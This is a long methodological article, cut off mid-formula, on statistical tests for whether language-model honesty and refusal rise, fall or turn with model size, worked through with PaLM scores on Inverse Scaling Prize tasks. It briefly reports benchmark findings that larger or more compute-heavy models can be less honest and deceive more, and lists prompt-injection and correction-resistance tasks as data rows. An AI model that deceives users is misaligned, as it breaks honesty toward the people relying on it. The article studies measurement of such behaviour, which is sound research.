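# Testing whether honesty and refusal rise, fall or turn with language model size: order-restricted methods

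## What do scaling claims about honesty and refusal say, and on what data do they rest?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and its size is its number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. Developers tend to release models of several sizes together as a *model family*. The models in a family share a name and broadly the same design and training recipe, so they differ mainly in size. Larger models predict text better and do better on most tests, but it is less clear whether they behave better. Researchers have reported that honesty or refusal improves with size, worsens, worsens and then recovers, or does not change. These claims are about which model scores higher, so they can hold even when the score has no meaningful unit. Order-restricted inference is the part of statistics that deals with such claims, using hypotheses stated as inequalities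 between groups.

Honesty here mostly means that a model does not contradict the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) ranks 27 models by training compute and finds that those trained with more compute tend to be less honest, with a Spearman (rank) correlation of about −0.60. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) finds that two deception scores tend to fall as parameter count rises, though weakly; size accounts for roughly a third of the variation. In *DeepSight* (2026), open models above 30 billion parameters average 0.47 on MASK and smaller ones average 0.40. The two MASK results therefore point in opposite directions, but the first ranks models by compute and the second splits them by size.

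Refusal is harder to interpret because a model should decline some requests and answer others, so a higher refusal rate is not always better. *RefusalBench* (2025) tests whether models refuse when the text supplied to them does not support an answer. Refusal accuracy rises steadily with size in the OLMo family, from 5.1 to 19.3 per cent, but stays below 17 per cent at every size of Qwen. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) finds no effect of parameter count on the refusal rate. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) finds refusal more stable within families than across them, which suggests that safety training matters more than size. This is a reason to compare sizes within a family where possible.

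### The claims as inequalities

Take *k* models from one family and number them from smallest to largest. Let pᵢ be the probability that model *i* shows the desired behaviour on a question of the relevant kind. The *score* is an estimate of pᵢ, usually the share of test questions on which the model did the right thing. The hypotheses are then:

- No effect of size: p₁ = p₂ = … = pₖ.
- Positive scaling: p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ pₖ, with at least one strict inequality.
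- Inverse scaling: p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ pₖ, with at least one strict inequality.
- U-shaped scaling: p₁ ≥ … ≥ pₘ ≤ … ≤ pₖ for some size *m* between the smallest and the largest, with a strict inequality on each side of *m*.

Inverted-U scaling reverses the signs in the last line. If the score measures something bad, such as deception or prediction loss, one has to flip it before applying any of this.

These shapes do not cover every possible pattern. Four different scores can be ordered in 24 ways. One is positive scaling, one is inverse scaling, six are U-shaped and six are inverted U's. The other ten change direction twice.

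*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) uses a looser definition of inverse scaling. It counts a benchmark problem as inverse scaling when models of up to 10 billion parameters do better on average than models above 70 billion. By that standard, 115 of 1,485 problems qualify. But comparing two averages doesn't show how performance changes between those sizes. With so many problems, smaller models will also beat larger ones on some by chance. Because the 115 problems were selected for having a gap in that direction, their average gap of 28.4 points probably overstates the real effect.

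### Null hypothesis, p-value, power

A finite set of questions gives only estimates of the pᵢ, so checking the inequalities requires a statistical test. The *null hypothesis* is the statement that the test may reject, often "no effect of size". The *p-value* is the probability of getting data at least as far from the null hypothesis as the observed data, if that hypothesis were true. A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis, but a large one does not establish that it is true. *Power* is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when a particular alternative is true. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 45 and 50 per cent. An ordinary two-sided test at the 5 per cent level detects the difference about 23 per cent of the time with 300 independent questions for each model, and about 61 per cent of the time with 1,000. Many published claims of "no trend" may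 result from low power.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Most of the systematic data on falling curves comes from a public contest that ran from June to October 2022. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe how it worked. Entrants submitted a dataset of text-completion problems, an argument for its importance and a plot of results on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers asked for at least 300 examples and recommended about 1,000. They then ran each entry on several further model series, including unreleased ones from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that an entrant could not win by tuning a dataset to the quirks of GPT-3. Crowd workers checked a sample of the answers in each winning dataset. (A true-or-false quiz with its labels switched would show beautiful inverse scaling and mean nothing.)

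The contest drew 99 submissions, 50 in its first round and 49 in its second. *Inverse Scaling Prize: Second Round Winners*, the organisers' announcement, reports "over 80 unique submissions", probably because entrants could revise and resubmit a first-round entry. Eleven tasks won third prizes of $5,000 each. No entry met the criteria for a second prize or the grand prize.

Ten of the eleven winning tasks use classification loss, though their published curves show accuracy. For classification loss, the model assigns a probability to each listed answer, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability on the correct one. The eleventh task, Prompt Injection, uses the loss on one specified continuation, so a model can do worse simply by assigning a higher probability to a wrong continuation.

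The rubric's standard for winning tasks was "approximately monotonic" inverse scaling, with "strictly monotonic" reserved for the grand prize, so a winning task's curve could still rise in places. More importantly, the organisers picked these eleven tasks because their curves fell, so a small p-value for a decline on the contest's own models would overstate the evidence. The held-out series reduce this problem, but results on a model family that played no part in the selection are more informative.

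### The re-evaluation on PaLM

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports such results for all eleven tasks on PaLM, a family of Google models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters (1B, 8B and so on). The largest PaLM model has about twice as many parameters as the largest model in the contest, and Google trained it with about five times as much compute as any contest model. The prompts and scoring followed those of the contest. The figures below are percentages correct, except in the last row, where lower is better.

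| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Label given by Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation QA (NeQA) | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
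| Pattern Matching Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Positive |
| Prompt Injection (loss) | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Inverse |

Four tasks stayed inverse, six became U-shaped and one showed positive scaling. Sig Figs, which asks for rounding to a given number of significant figures, is the clearest example of how adding one model can change the trend. Its score falls at every step up to 62B, but the 540B model scores higher than all the others. Memo Trap's score also falls at every step until the 540B model. Not every turn depends on the largest model, since Modus Tollens, Hindsight Neglect and Resisting Correction already turn between 8B and 62B. PaLM also differs from the contest's model families in more than size,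 so the change of verdict cannot be attributed to size alone. Within PaLM, the 1B model was trained on far less text than the rest.

The prompt also affects the scaling trend. When Wei and colleagues put one worked example before each question, the trend on all four inverse-scaling tasks became U-shaped or flat. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) reports a similar effect in newer models. It re-tested 375 cases in which a smaller vision-language model had beaten a larger one, this time asking for step-by-step reasoning. The order reversed in 101 cases, and the smaller model kept a clear advantage in 96.

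The PaLM results are still useful as a lesson about extrapolation, but they don't describe current systems. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reran nine of the prize tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, and found mostly flat or rising results. However, it plots them against the length of a model's reasoning, so they do not extend the PaLM curves.

Most of the prize tasks test reasoning or instruction-following. None measures honesty in the sense above or the refusal of harmful requests. TruthfulQA, an older benchmark of common misconceptions, comes closer to measuring honesty. The prize tasks are still useful here because Wei and colleagues published a score for every model size.

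### The NeQA row, and why a curve might turn

NeQA consists of multiple-choice questions from an existing dataset, with "not" inserted after "is" so that the correct answer switches. In McKenzie and colleagues' example, the question is what a beagle is *not* a type of, the options are "dog" and "pigeon", and the correct answer is "pigeon".

The contest version has 300 questions, so PaLM's percentages correspond to 131, 139, 87 and 120 correct answers at 1B, 8B, 62B and 540B. Guessing would give 150 on average, and all four models score below that. Read literally, the row is one of the zigzags, since the count rises by 8, falls by 52, then rises by 33. The first rise could easily be noise. If the two smallest models had equal true accuracy and their answers were independent, a gap of 8 or more in either direction would occur about half the time. Wei and colleagues call the row U-shaped, a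 label compatible with the initial rise. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the largest PaLM model still does worse on the task than the smallest.

A single value can determine whether a scaling curve counts as U-shaped. In an early version of their paper, Wei and colleagues accidentally swapped the 62B results for NeQA and Hindsight Neglect, so NeQA did not count as U-shaped. With the figures in the present table, the swap would make the NeQA row 43.7, 46.3, 44.8, 40.0, which is a shallow inverted U.

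Wei and colleagues suggest that performance falls and then recovers because of a *distractor task*, an easier problem that resembles the real one. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models solve the distractor, which here means answering the question as if the "not" were absent, so they systematically give the wrong answer. Large models do the real task. Wei and colleagues call this hypothesis speculative and did not test it.

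Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, did test a version of it, on a larger NeQA collection of their own. They measured separately how well models answer the original questions and how well they distinguish these from the negated ones. The first ability rose roughly in a straight line with scale. The second stayed low and then rose abruptly. A simplified model shows how the two combine. Let q be the share of original questions that a model gets right and u the share of cases in which it takes the negation into account, and suppose that the two are independent. Accuracy on the negated questions is then

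uq + (1 − u)(1 − q) = ½ + 2(u − ½)(q − ½).

Getting better at the original questions lowers the score when u is below one half and raises it when u is above one half. A model that ignored every "not" and answered 71 per cent of the original questions correctly would score 29 per cent. The 62B model scored 29 per cent, but nothing in the PaLM data shows that it reached that score this way.

I don't think the data establish this explanation, but it has some independent support. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that on a negated question about thermodynamics, small models are most confident in the answer that would be right without the negation.

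Zhang and colleagues' evidence is limited because, to make the pattern more visible, they drew 100 questions from a subset whose original versions already showed clear positive scaling. The account also allows a falling, U-shaped or rising curve, depending on where u starts to rise sharply, so the shape alone is weak evidence for or against it. The separate measurements of the two abilities are stronger evidence.

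### Trend, monotonicity and turning

Discussions of scaling often conflate three questions. The first is whether there is a trend. The null hypothesis is that pᵢ is the same at all sizes, and the test is for an overall rise or fall. Redefine is an easy case because it falls at every step, from 71.5 to 64.7, 56.7 and 44.1 per cent. But a curve can have a trend without following it at every step. NeQA, for example, falls more in the middle than it rises at the end.

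A test of whether the curve is monotone throughout uses the order itself, say p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃ ≥ p₄, as the null hypothesis. Steps in the wrong direction are evidence against it. For NeQA, those are the 8 extra correct answers at 8B and the 33 at 540B. If the test fails to reject, the curve may be monotone, or there may have been too few questions to detect that it is not.

Showing that a curve is U-shaped requires evidence that it falls and later rises. Rejecting the hypothesis that the curve never increases with model size is evidence only of a rise. Rejecting the hypothesis that size has no effect need not establish either the initial fall or the later rise. A U-shaped curve can also have no overall trend, if the rise cancels the fall.

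## Which of these claims survive a monotone rescaling of the score?

The definitions of positive, inverse and U-shaped scaling use only inequalities. If each model has a single score, a monotone rescaling of that score therefore doesn't change which definition applies. The result can change if the score is an average of graded marks and the rescaling is applied to the marks. Measurement theory, the study of what numbers can represent about the things they are assigned to, formalizes this distinction.

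### Scale types and meaningful claims

A committee of the British Association debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured, without reaching agreement. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that measurement is the assignment of numerals to things according to rules, and that different rules produce different kinds of scale. He classified scales by which changes to the numbers preserve the information in them.

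| Scale | Changes that do no damage | Example | A statistic that becomes usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one substitution | Football shirt numbers | Most common value |
| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | Hardness of minerals | Median |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius | Mean |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length, counts | Coefficient of variation |

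*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates Stevens's rule as saying that one should use only statistics that stay the same when one legitimate set of numbers replaces another. Later theorists extended the rule to statements. *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* quotes Fred Roberts's definition, under which a statement is meaningful if its truth value stays the same under any admissible transformation of every scale in it. Admissible transformations are the changes listed in the second column. For example, 20 °C is numerically twice 10 °C, but the same temperatures are 68 °F and 50 °F, and 68 is not twice 50. "Twice as warm" is therefore not meaningful for these scales, while "warmer" is.

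Accuracy is a ratio scale when it is a count of correct answers, so it is meaningful to say that PaLM's 62B model got 52 fewer NeQA questions right than the 8B model. But researchers usually want to know about something broader, such as how well a model handles negation or how honest it is. Mayo-Wilson (2025), in *Measured Inference*, separates the *statistical hypothesis*, which concerns the data from one experimental set-up, from the *research hypothesis*, which extends beyond it. Nobody has shown that a rise from 40 to 50 per cent on an honesty benchmark represents the same increase in honesty as a rise from 80 to 90. Treating such a score as ordinal avoids assuming this.

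Even the ordinal reading is valid only if a higher score indicates more of the trait. A refusal rate that mixes harmful and harmless requests does not meet this condition.

### Why the shapes survive

Let s₁, …, sₖ be the scores of the models, ordered from the smallest model to the largest, and let f be a strictly increasing function, so that a < b implies f(a) < f(b). Likewise, a > b implies f(a) > f(b), and a = b implies f(a) = f(b). One of these three cases always holds, so every comparison between two scores comes out the same before and after the rescaling.

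The claim that a score never decreases across k model sizes consists of k − 1 comparisons between neighbouring sizes, sᵢ ≤ sᵢ₊₁, and a monotone rescaling doesn't change whether each one is true. The claim that the score falls and then rises consists of similar comparisons, with the sign reversed up to the turning point, so the rescaled curve has the same shape and turns at the same model. None of these comparisons depends on the distances between model sizes, so both claims also hold whether a plot shows parameters or their logarithm.

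Conversely, only claims about the order of the scores survive every rescaling. If two rows of scores have the same order, including any ties, some strictly increasing function turns the first row into the second. A claim that survives every rescaling is therefore true of both rows or false of both. Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, use this idea to divide the possible rows of scores into classes so that rescaling never moves a row from one class to another. Four models can be ordered in 75 ways, counting ties. An ordinal reading of the NeQA scores on PaLM contains only the order of the models, which from worst to best is 62B, 540B, 1B, 8B.

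The proof requires the same strictly increasing function for every model. If graders are stricter with a large model's answers than with a small model's, the two scores are on different scales, and comparing them may reveal nothing about the models. Rounding is not strictly increasing, because it can turn a small difference into a tie. A curve that never decreases still never decreases after rounding, but it may become completely flat, and then it does not count as positive scaling.

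### Slopes, drops and curvature

Many statements about scaling curves depend on the distances between scores. Between 1B and 8B, PaLM's accuracy falls on two of the prize tasks, from 54.6 to 33.5 per cent on Memo Trap and from 92.6 to 72.8 per cent on Resisting Correction. These are drops of 21.1 and 19.8 points, so the fall seems slightly larger on Memo Trap. The same accuracies can be expressed as log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), a common scale for probabilities that stretches differences near 0 and 1. On that scale the drop is 0.87 on Memo Trap and 1.54 on Resisting Correction, almost twice as large. Neither scale is wrong, and accuracy falls on both tasks whichever is used, but which task has the larger fall depends on the scale.

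Claims about curvature don't survive a monotone rescaling either. PaLM's accuracy on Redefine falls faster at each step, by 6.8, 8.0 and 12.6 points. Replacing the four scores with 4, 3, 2 and 1 keeps their order but makes the decline a straight line.

Geoffrey Loftus raised this problem in 1978, when he criticised psychology experiments that compared how fast two groups forget. Mayo-Wilson illustrates the criticism with a case where the probability of recall falls by about 0.25 in one group and 0.08 in the other. If recall always increases with memory strength, but steeply in one region and slowly in another, memory strength can fall by 0.2 in the first group and 0.3 in the second.

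Some comparisons of distances do survive, namely those where one interval lies inside the other. On NeQA, PaLM falls from 46.3 to 29.0 per cent and then recovers to 40.0. The fall covers the whole range of the recovery and more, so it remains larger under every strictly increasing rescaling. Either the first rise (43.7 to 46.3) or the last (29.0 to 40.0) can be larger, depending on the rescaling, because these intervals do not overlap.

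### The sharpness of a jump

The best-known dispute about scale in this field concerned *emergent abilities*, which small models lack and large ones seem to acquire abruptly, at a size nobody predicted. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the abruptness comes from the metric.

Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all L of its tokens (the pieces of text that a model writes one at a time) are correct. If the model gets each token right with probability p and errors are independent, accuracy is p^L. Let p be 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in five models of increasing size. With L = 10, accuracy is 0.1, 0.6, 2.8, 10.7 and 34.9 per cent. On a plot of these accuracies, the ability seems to appear suddenly, although p rises in equal steps.

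In this simple model, p^L is a strictly increasing function of p, so exact-match accuracy is a monotone rescaling of per-token accuracy. Both rise at every step, and the disagreement is only about how sudden the rise looks.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they replaced accuracy with the number of token edits needed to correct an answer, the jumps became gradual improvements. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, they found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics: exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

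The other part of their explanation was a shortage of test questions. In the example above, the smallest model would answer on average about 0.3 of 300 questions correctly, so it would usually score zero. Its true accuracy is above zero and below the next model's, but the data would often show a tie. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, even the small models scored above chance.

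Unlike p^L, the multiple-choice grade on a single question is not a strictly increasing function of the probability of the right answer. It cuts a continuous quantity at a threshold, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats as a standard source of apparent jumps. The grade can stay at 0 while the probability of the right answer climbs, so it can hide a real improvement.

The main reply came from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models and compared them by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text. On four benchmarks of exam questions and mathematics problems, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. They repeated the analysis with continuous metrics for the two exam benchmarks and still found the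 threshold.

The claim that scores stay equal and then rise is better than the claim that "the ability jumps", because it concerns the order of the scores, which a strictly increasing rescaling preserves. It is hard to establish, though, because a very slow rise looks level in a finite sample. One of the continuous metrics kept improving before the threshold, although Du and colleagues doubt that this reflected progress on the task.

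The dispute has since become less absolute. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) agrees, pointing to sharp transitions in continuous metrics and within single training runs. Even with a continuous metric, how sharp a rise looks depends on the scale, because any strictly rising row of scores can be rescaled into a straight line. Calling a rise sharp therefore requires a reason to prefer one scale. The first group's reason was predictability. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that they did not object to discontinuous metrics as such, only to inferring from them that the underlying change was unpredictable.

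### The trap: averaging before or after rescaling

The proof applies to rescaling each model's final score. Benchmark scores are usually averages over many answers, and the proof does not cover rescaling the marks for individual answers before averaging them.

Suppose a grader marks honesty on four levels, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The small model always gets a 2. The large model gets a 1 half the time and a 4 half the time. Their means are 2 and 2.5, so the large model looks more honest. But the levels are only ordered categories, so another grader could equally number them 1, 3, 3.5 and 4. The small model's mean is then 3 and the large model's is still 2.5, so the small model now looks more honest, even though the answers and their ranking are unchanged.

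With three models, the recoding can also change the shape of the curve. Suppose the two models above are the small and medium ones, and a large model always scores 3. The means are then 2, 2.5 and 3, which is positive scaling. After the recoding they are 3, 2.5 and 3.5, which is U-shaped.

Marichal and Mesiar give a similar example with pairs of numbers and identify which ways of combining marks are safe under monotone rescaling. Suppose the combined value should not depend on the order of the marks, should equal the common mark when all marks agree, and should never fall when a mark rises. Then, for scales without endpoints, the only candidates are the order statistics, which are the lowest mark, the second lowest and so on up to the highest. The median of an odd number of marks is one of these.

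The median of an even number of marks does not survive a monotone rescaling if it is computed as usual, by averaging the two middle marks. For the two-level model above, the lower middle mark is 1 and the upper is 4, so it is worse than the small model by one of these and better by the other. Stevens made a related complaint about researchers who interpolate percentiles on ordinal scales.

Averaging across tasks creates the same problem, even with real data and plain accuracies. On Resisting Correction and Sig Figs, the smallest PaLM model (1B) scores 92.6 and 40.8 per cent, an average of 66.7, while the largest (540B) scores 82.7 and 59.9 per cent, an average of 71.3. The largest model has the higher average accuracy, but if each accuracy is converted to log-odds before averaging, the smallest scores higher, at 1.08 against 0.98. A safety index built from several benchmarks can therefore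 rise or fall with size depending on how its designers normalised each score.

### The repair: dominance at every threshold

The whole distribution of graded marks is sometimes enough to establish an order between models, but the mean alone is not. The larger model *stochastically dominates* the smaller one if, on a random question, it is at least as likely to reach every mark and more likely to reach at least one. The cumulative distribution function F(x) is the probability of a value of at most x. In the usual formal definition, given in *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects* (2026), the dominating variable has a smaller or equal F at every x and a strictly smaller F at some x.

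To see why this solves the problem, write the levels as u₁ < u₂ < … < u_L and recode them with any strictly increasing f. The mean of the recoded marks is

E[f(Y)] = f(u₁) + Σⱼ [f(uⱼ) − f(uⱼ₋₁)] · P(Y ≥ uⱼ), with j running from 2 to L.

An answer's score is the lowest mark plus the gaps between adjacent marks, up to the mark it received. A model's mean score is therefore the lowest mark plus the sum of each gap multiplied by the probability that an answer reaches the mark above it. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2018) uses the same decomposition in its proof that dominance implies a higher mean. Recoding the scores can change the sizes of the gaps, but they stay positive and the probabilities stay the same. So if the larger model is at least as likely to reach every mark, and more likely to reach at least one, its mean is higher under every recoding.

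The converse also holds. If the larger model has a lower probability at even one threshold, a recoding that makes that step large enough relative to the others will give the larger model a lower mean score.

In the example, the small model reaches at least level 2 with probability 1, and the large model does so with probability ½. The small model never reaches level 3 or 4, while the large model reaches both thresholds with probability ½, so neither model dominates the other. The large model has the higher mean exactly when the score gap between levels 2 and 4 is larger than the gap between levels 1 and 2. Whether it is "more honest" depends on whether avoiding the worst answers matters more than giving the best ones, which no statistical method can decide.

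Positive scaling in a family of models survives any monotone rescaling of the score if each model is at least as likely as the next smaller one to reach every threshold, and strictly more likely in at least one case. With four models and four score levels, this means testing nine inequalities instead of the three for average scores, and all nine are uncertain because the data are finite. U-shaped scaling survives if the probabilities at every threshold fall up to the same model and rise after it, with at least one strict fall and one strict rise. If the probabilities turn at different models, the shape of the average curve may depend on the rescaling.

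Dominance also lets us draw conclusions about a quantity that nobody recorded. Mayo-Wilson imagines two cross-country teams whose finishing places are known but whose times are not. If every runner on the first team finished ahead of every runner on the second, the first team had the faster average time. He notes that this conclusion holds even if the first team's places only dominate the second's.

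Other comparisons between distributions share this property. *Nonparametric inference under a monotone hazard ratio order* (2022) studies one of them and shows that changing the time scale does not affect it. Second-order dominance, which takes account of spread, lacks the property because it compares areas under the distribution functions, and these areas depend on the distances between scores. In the example, the small model does not second-order dominate the large one with the marks 1 to 4, but it does after the recoding.

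Yes/no outcomes avoid this difficulty because they have only one threshold. If a wrong answer scores a and a right answer scores b, with b > a, a model with accuracy p has a mean score of a + (b − a)p, which increases with p. Scoring NeQA as −1 for a wrong answer and +1 for a right one changes PaLM's row to −12.6, −7.4, −42.0 and −20.0 per cent, ranked as before.

Rescaling a yes-or-no score can't change which model has the higher average, but changing what counts as a yes can. If the four-level honesty grades were reduced to pass or fail, the small model would have the higher pass rate with a pass mark of 2, and the large model would with a pass mark of 3. The same choice arises when a study reduces graded refusal categories to a single refusal rate.

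### Changing the metric is a different operation

Rescaling applies a function to each model's final score, whereas changing the metric computes a different score from the model's outputs. Papers sometimes describe both as "plotting the results on another scale", but the invariance proof covers only rescaling.

Taking logarithms before averaging can be a change of metric. Suppose model A gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 on each of two questions, and model B gives it 0.9 on one and 0.2 on the other. The average probabilities are 0.50 for A and 0.55 for B, so B is better. The average log losses (negative logarithms of the same probabilities) are 0.69 for A and 0.86 for B, and lower is better, so A is better by this metric, although both metrics give the same ranking on any single question.

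Accuracy and log loss can disagree about which model is better, because accuracy ignores how confident the model was. Suppose, as an invented example, that two models answer two-choice questions. The small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.55 on half of them and 0.45 on the other half. The large model gives it 0.95 on 70 per cent of them and 0.02 on the other 30 per cent. Accuracy rises from 50 to 70 per cent, but log loss worsens from 0.70 to 1.21 because the large model is very confident when it is wrong. No strictly monotone function therefore converts one metric into the other across all models.

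Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how this happens on real multiple-choice benchmarks. They followed each question through the steps that lead from a model's raw output to its accuracy, in five model families:

1. The log-probability of the correct choice becomes a probability. This is a monotone rescaling, and it left the rank correlations between score and training compute unchanged.
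2. The probability of the correct choice becomes its share of the probability on all the listed choices. This brings in the wrong choices, so it is not a rescaling.
3. The share becomes 1 if the correct choice has the highest probability, and 0 otherwise.

On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90 per cent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 between compute and log-probability. After the second step only about 40 per cent did, and the third step lowered the correlations again. The paper's example for the last step is a four-choice question where the correct answer has probability 0.4. The model is right if the other 0.6 is spread evenly over the wrong answers, but wrong if it all falls on one of them. These results show that the link with scale weakens between log-probability and accuracy, but not that accuracy and loss go in opposite directions as models grow.

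The Brier score is not a neutral substitute, because it can improve without any progress on the task. It sums the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the choices and the ideal values, which are 1 for the correct choice and 0 for the rest. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four choices a probability of 0.25. If the other 0.75 is all on one wrong choice, the Brier score is 1.125. If it is spread evenly over the three wrong choices, the score is 0.75, which is better, although the probability of the correct choice is the same. In Du and colleagues' experiments, the score also improved before the threshold without any progress on the task.

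A metric can also turn with model size when accuracy does not. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* takes six datasets on which models show emergent abilities, divides the questions in each into three difficulty groups, and scores them with a variant of the Brier score. Performance on the hardest group follows a U, while performance on the easiest rises, falls and then climbs steadily. These patterns can offset each other in an overall average. Part of the contrast may come from the grouping, because the paper sorts questions by how the smaller models did on them. Larger models would tend to do better anyway on questions where the smaller ones happened to do unusually badly.

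The Inverse Scaling Prize scored most of its winning tasks by classification loss, and its published accuracy curves need not have the same shape as the loss curves. The contest also offered entrants a metric based on the difference in log-odds between two responses. McKenzie and colleagues found that this metric could produce spurious inverse scaling, but no winning task used it.

### Invariant hypotheses and invariant tests

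A monotone rescaling can change the result of a test even when no such rescaling affects the hypothesis being tested. PaLM's Modus Tollens scores at four model sizes are 100.0, 0.0, 57.7 and 76.0 per cent. With the sizes numbered 1 to 4, a least-squares line through these scores has a slope of −1.43 points per step, a downward trend. Taking the square root of each score keeps the order but changes the slope to +0.37, an upward trend.

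The models' ranks are the same on both scales. In order of size, they are 4, 1, 2 and 3, where 1 is the worst score. The larger model scores higher in three of the six possible pairs and lower in the other three, so a rank statistic that counts such pairs shows no overall direction.

Rank correlation passes Stevens's own test of invariance, because a monotone rescaling of the scores does not change their ranks. Stevens nevertheless classed it with the interval scales because its arithmetic treats the gaps between successive ranks as equal.

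A test can be valid even if its result depends on the scale. Mayo-Wilson describes two camps. "Bureaucrats" follow Stevens and forbid tests of means on ordinal data. "Libertarians" reply that if two groups have different means on some fixed numbering, their distributions must differ, whatever the numbers stand for. The libertarians are right, so a significant difference between two models' mean honesty grades is evidence that the models behave differently. It shows which model is more honest only if one dominates the other or there is a reason to prefer that numbering. Claims of positive or inverse scaling need one of these conditions because they assert a direction.

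If the p-value changes with the scale, a researcher can try several scales and report the most convenient result. A rank test prevents this, though the researcher can still choose the metric. In isotonic regression, the requirement that the curve never decreases is invariant to monotone rescaling, but the least-squares fit under that requirement is not.

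## Does the score rise or fall with size at all?

Trend tests and Pearson's chi-square test have the same null hypothesis, that size makes no difference. The chi-square test ignores the order of the models, so exchanging the scores of the smallest and the largest would not change its result. By using the order, a trend test can detect a steady rise or fall with fewer questions, but it detects other patterns badly, and some not at all.

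The choice of trend test depends on the form of the data. The Jonckheere–Terpstra test compares separate samples of marks, and the Cochran–Armitage test does the same for yes/no outcomes. Page's test is for models that all answered the same questions. Kendall's and Spearman's coefficients need only one score per model.

### The Jonckheere–Terpstra test

T. J. Terpstra devised this test in 1952 and Aimable Robert Jonckheere did so independently in 1954, according to ProofWiki's *Definition:Jonckheere-Terpstra Test/Historical Note*. Jonckheere called it "distribution-free" in the title of his paper. This means that the null distribution of the statistic does not depend on the shape of the distribution of marks, provided no two marks are equal. The test works on individual answers:

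1. Put the models in order of size before looking at the scores.
2. For each pair of models, compare every answer from the smaller model with every answer from the larger. Count 1 if the larger model's answer has the higher mark, ½ if the marks are equal and 0 otherwise.
3. Add up the counts from all pairs of models. The total is T.
4. Compare T with the mean and variance it would have if all the models had the same distribution of marks.

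Let Uᵢⱼ be the count for models i and j, nᵢ the number of answers from model i, and N the total number of answers. The formulas for marks without ties come from Terpstra (1952), in *The asymptotic normality and consistency of Kendall's test against trend*:

T = Σ Uᵢⱼ, over all pairs with i < j

E(T) = (N² − Σ nᵢ²) / 4

Var(T) = (N(N + 1)(2N + 1) − Σ nᵢ(nᵢ + 1)(2nᵢ + 1)) / 72

The mean, E(T), is half the number of comparisons, because under the null hypothesis the larger model is expected to score higher in half of them. In large samples z = (T − E(T)) / √Var(T) is approximately standard normal, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level in a two-sided test.

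Suppose a judge scores two answers from each of three models for honesty. The small model gets 1 and 3, the medium one 2 and 5, and the large one 4 and 6. The medium model scores higher than the small one in three of their four comparisons. The large model scores higher than the small one in all four and higher than the medium one in three of four. T is the sum of these counts, 10 out of a possible 12. Under the null hypothesis, T has a mean of 6 and a variance of 6.33, so z = 1.59 and the one-sided p is 0.056.

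Six answers are too few for the normal approximation, but a permutation test doesn't need it. If size makes no difference, all 90 ways of assigning the six marks, two to each model, are equally likely. Eight of these give a T of 10 or more, so the exact one-sided p is 8/90, or 0.089. With more data, a computer can reshuffle the marks many thousands of times instead of listing every arrangement. Odeh also developed a recursive formula for the exact distribution in *On the power of Jonckheere's k-sample test against ordered alternatives*.

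T depends only on which of two marks is higher, so no strictly increasing rescaling of the marks can change it. This avoids the problem with averages of graded marks, but it replaces the average with a different quantity, the chance that a random mark from one model is higher than a random mark from another. In the earlier case, one model always gets a 2 and another gets a 1 or a 4, each half the time. Each model is expected to have the higher mark in half the comparisons, so the expected value of T equals the null mean, even though the two models behave quite differently.

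Ties need a different variance. Let mⱼ be the number of answers that share the j-th distinct mark, and write A(x) = x(x − 1) and B(x) = x(x − 1)(x − 2). Terpstra's formula is then

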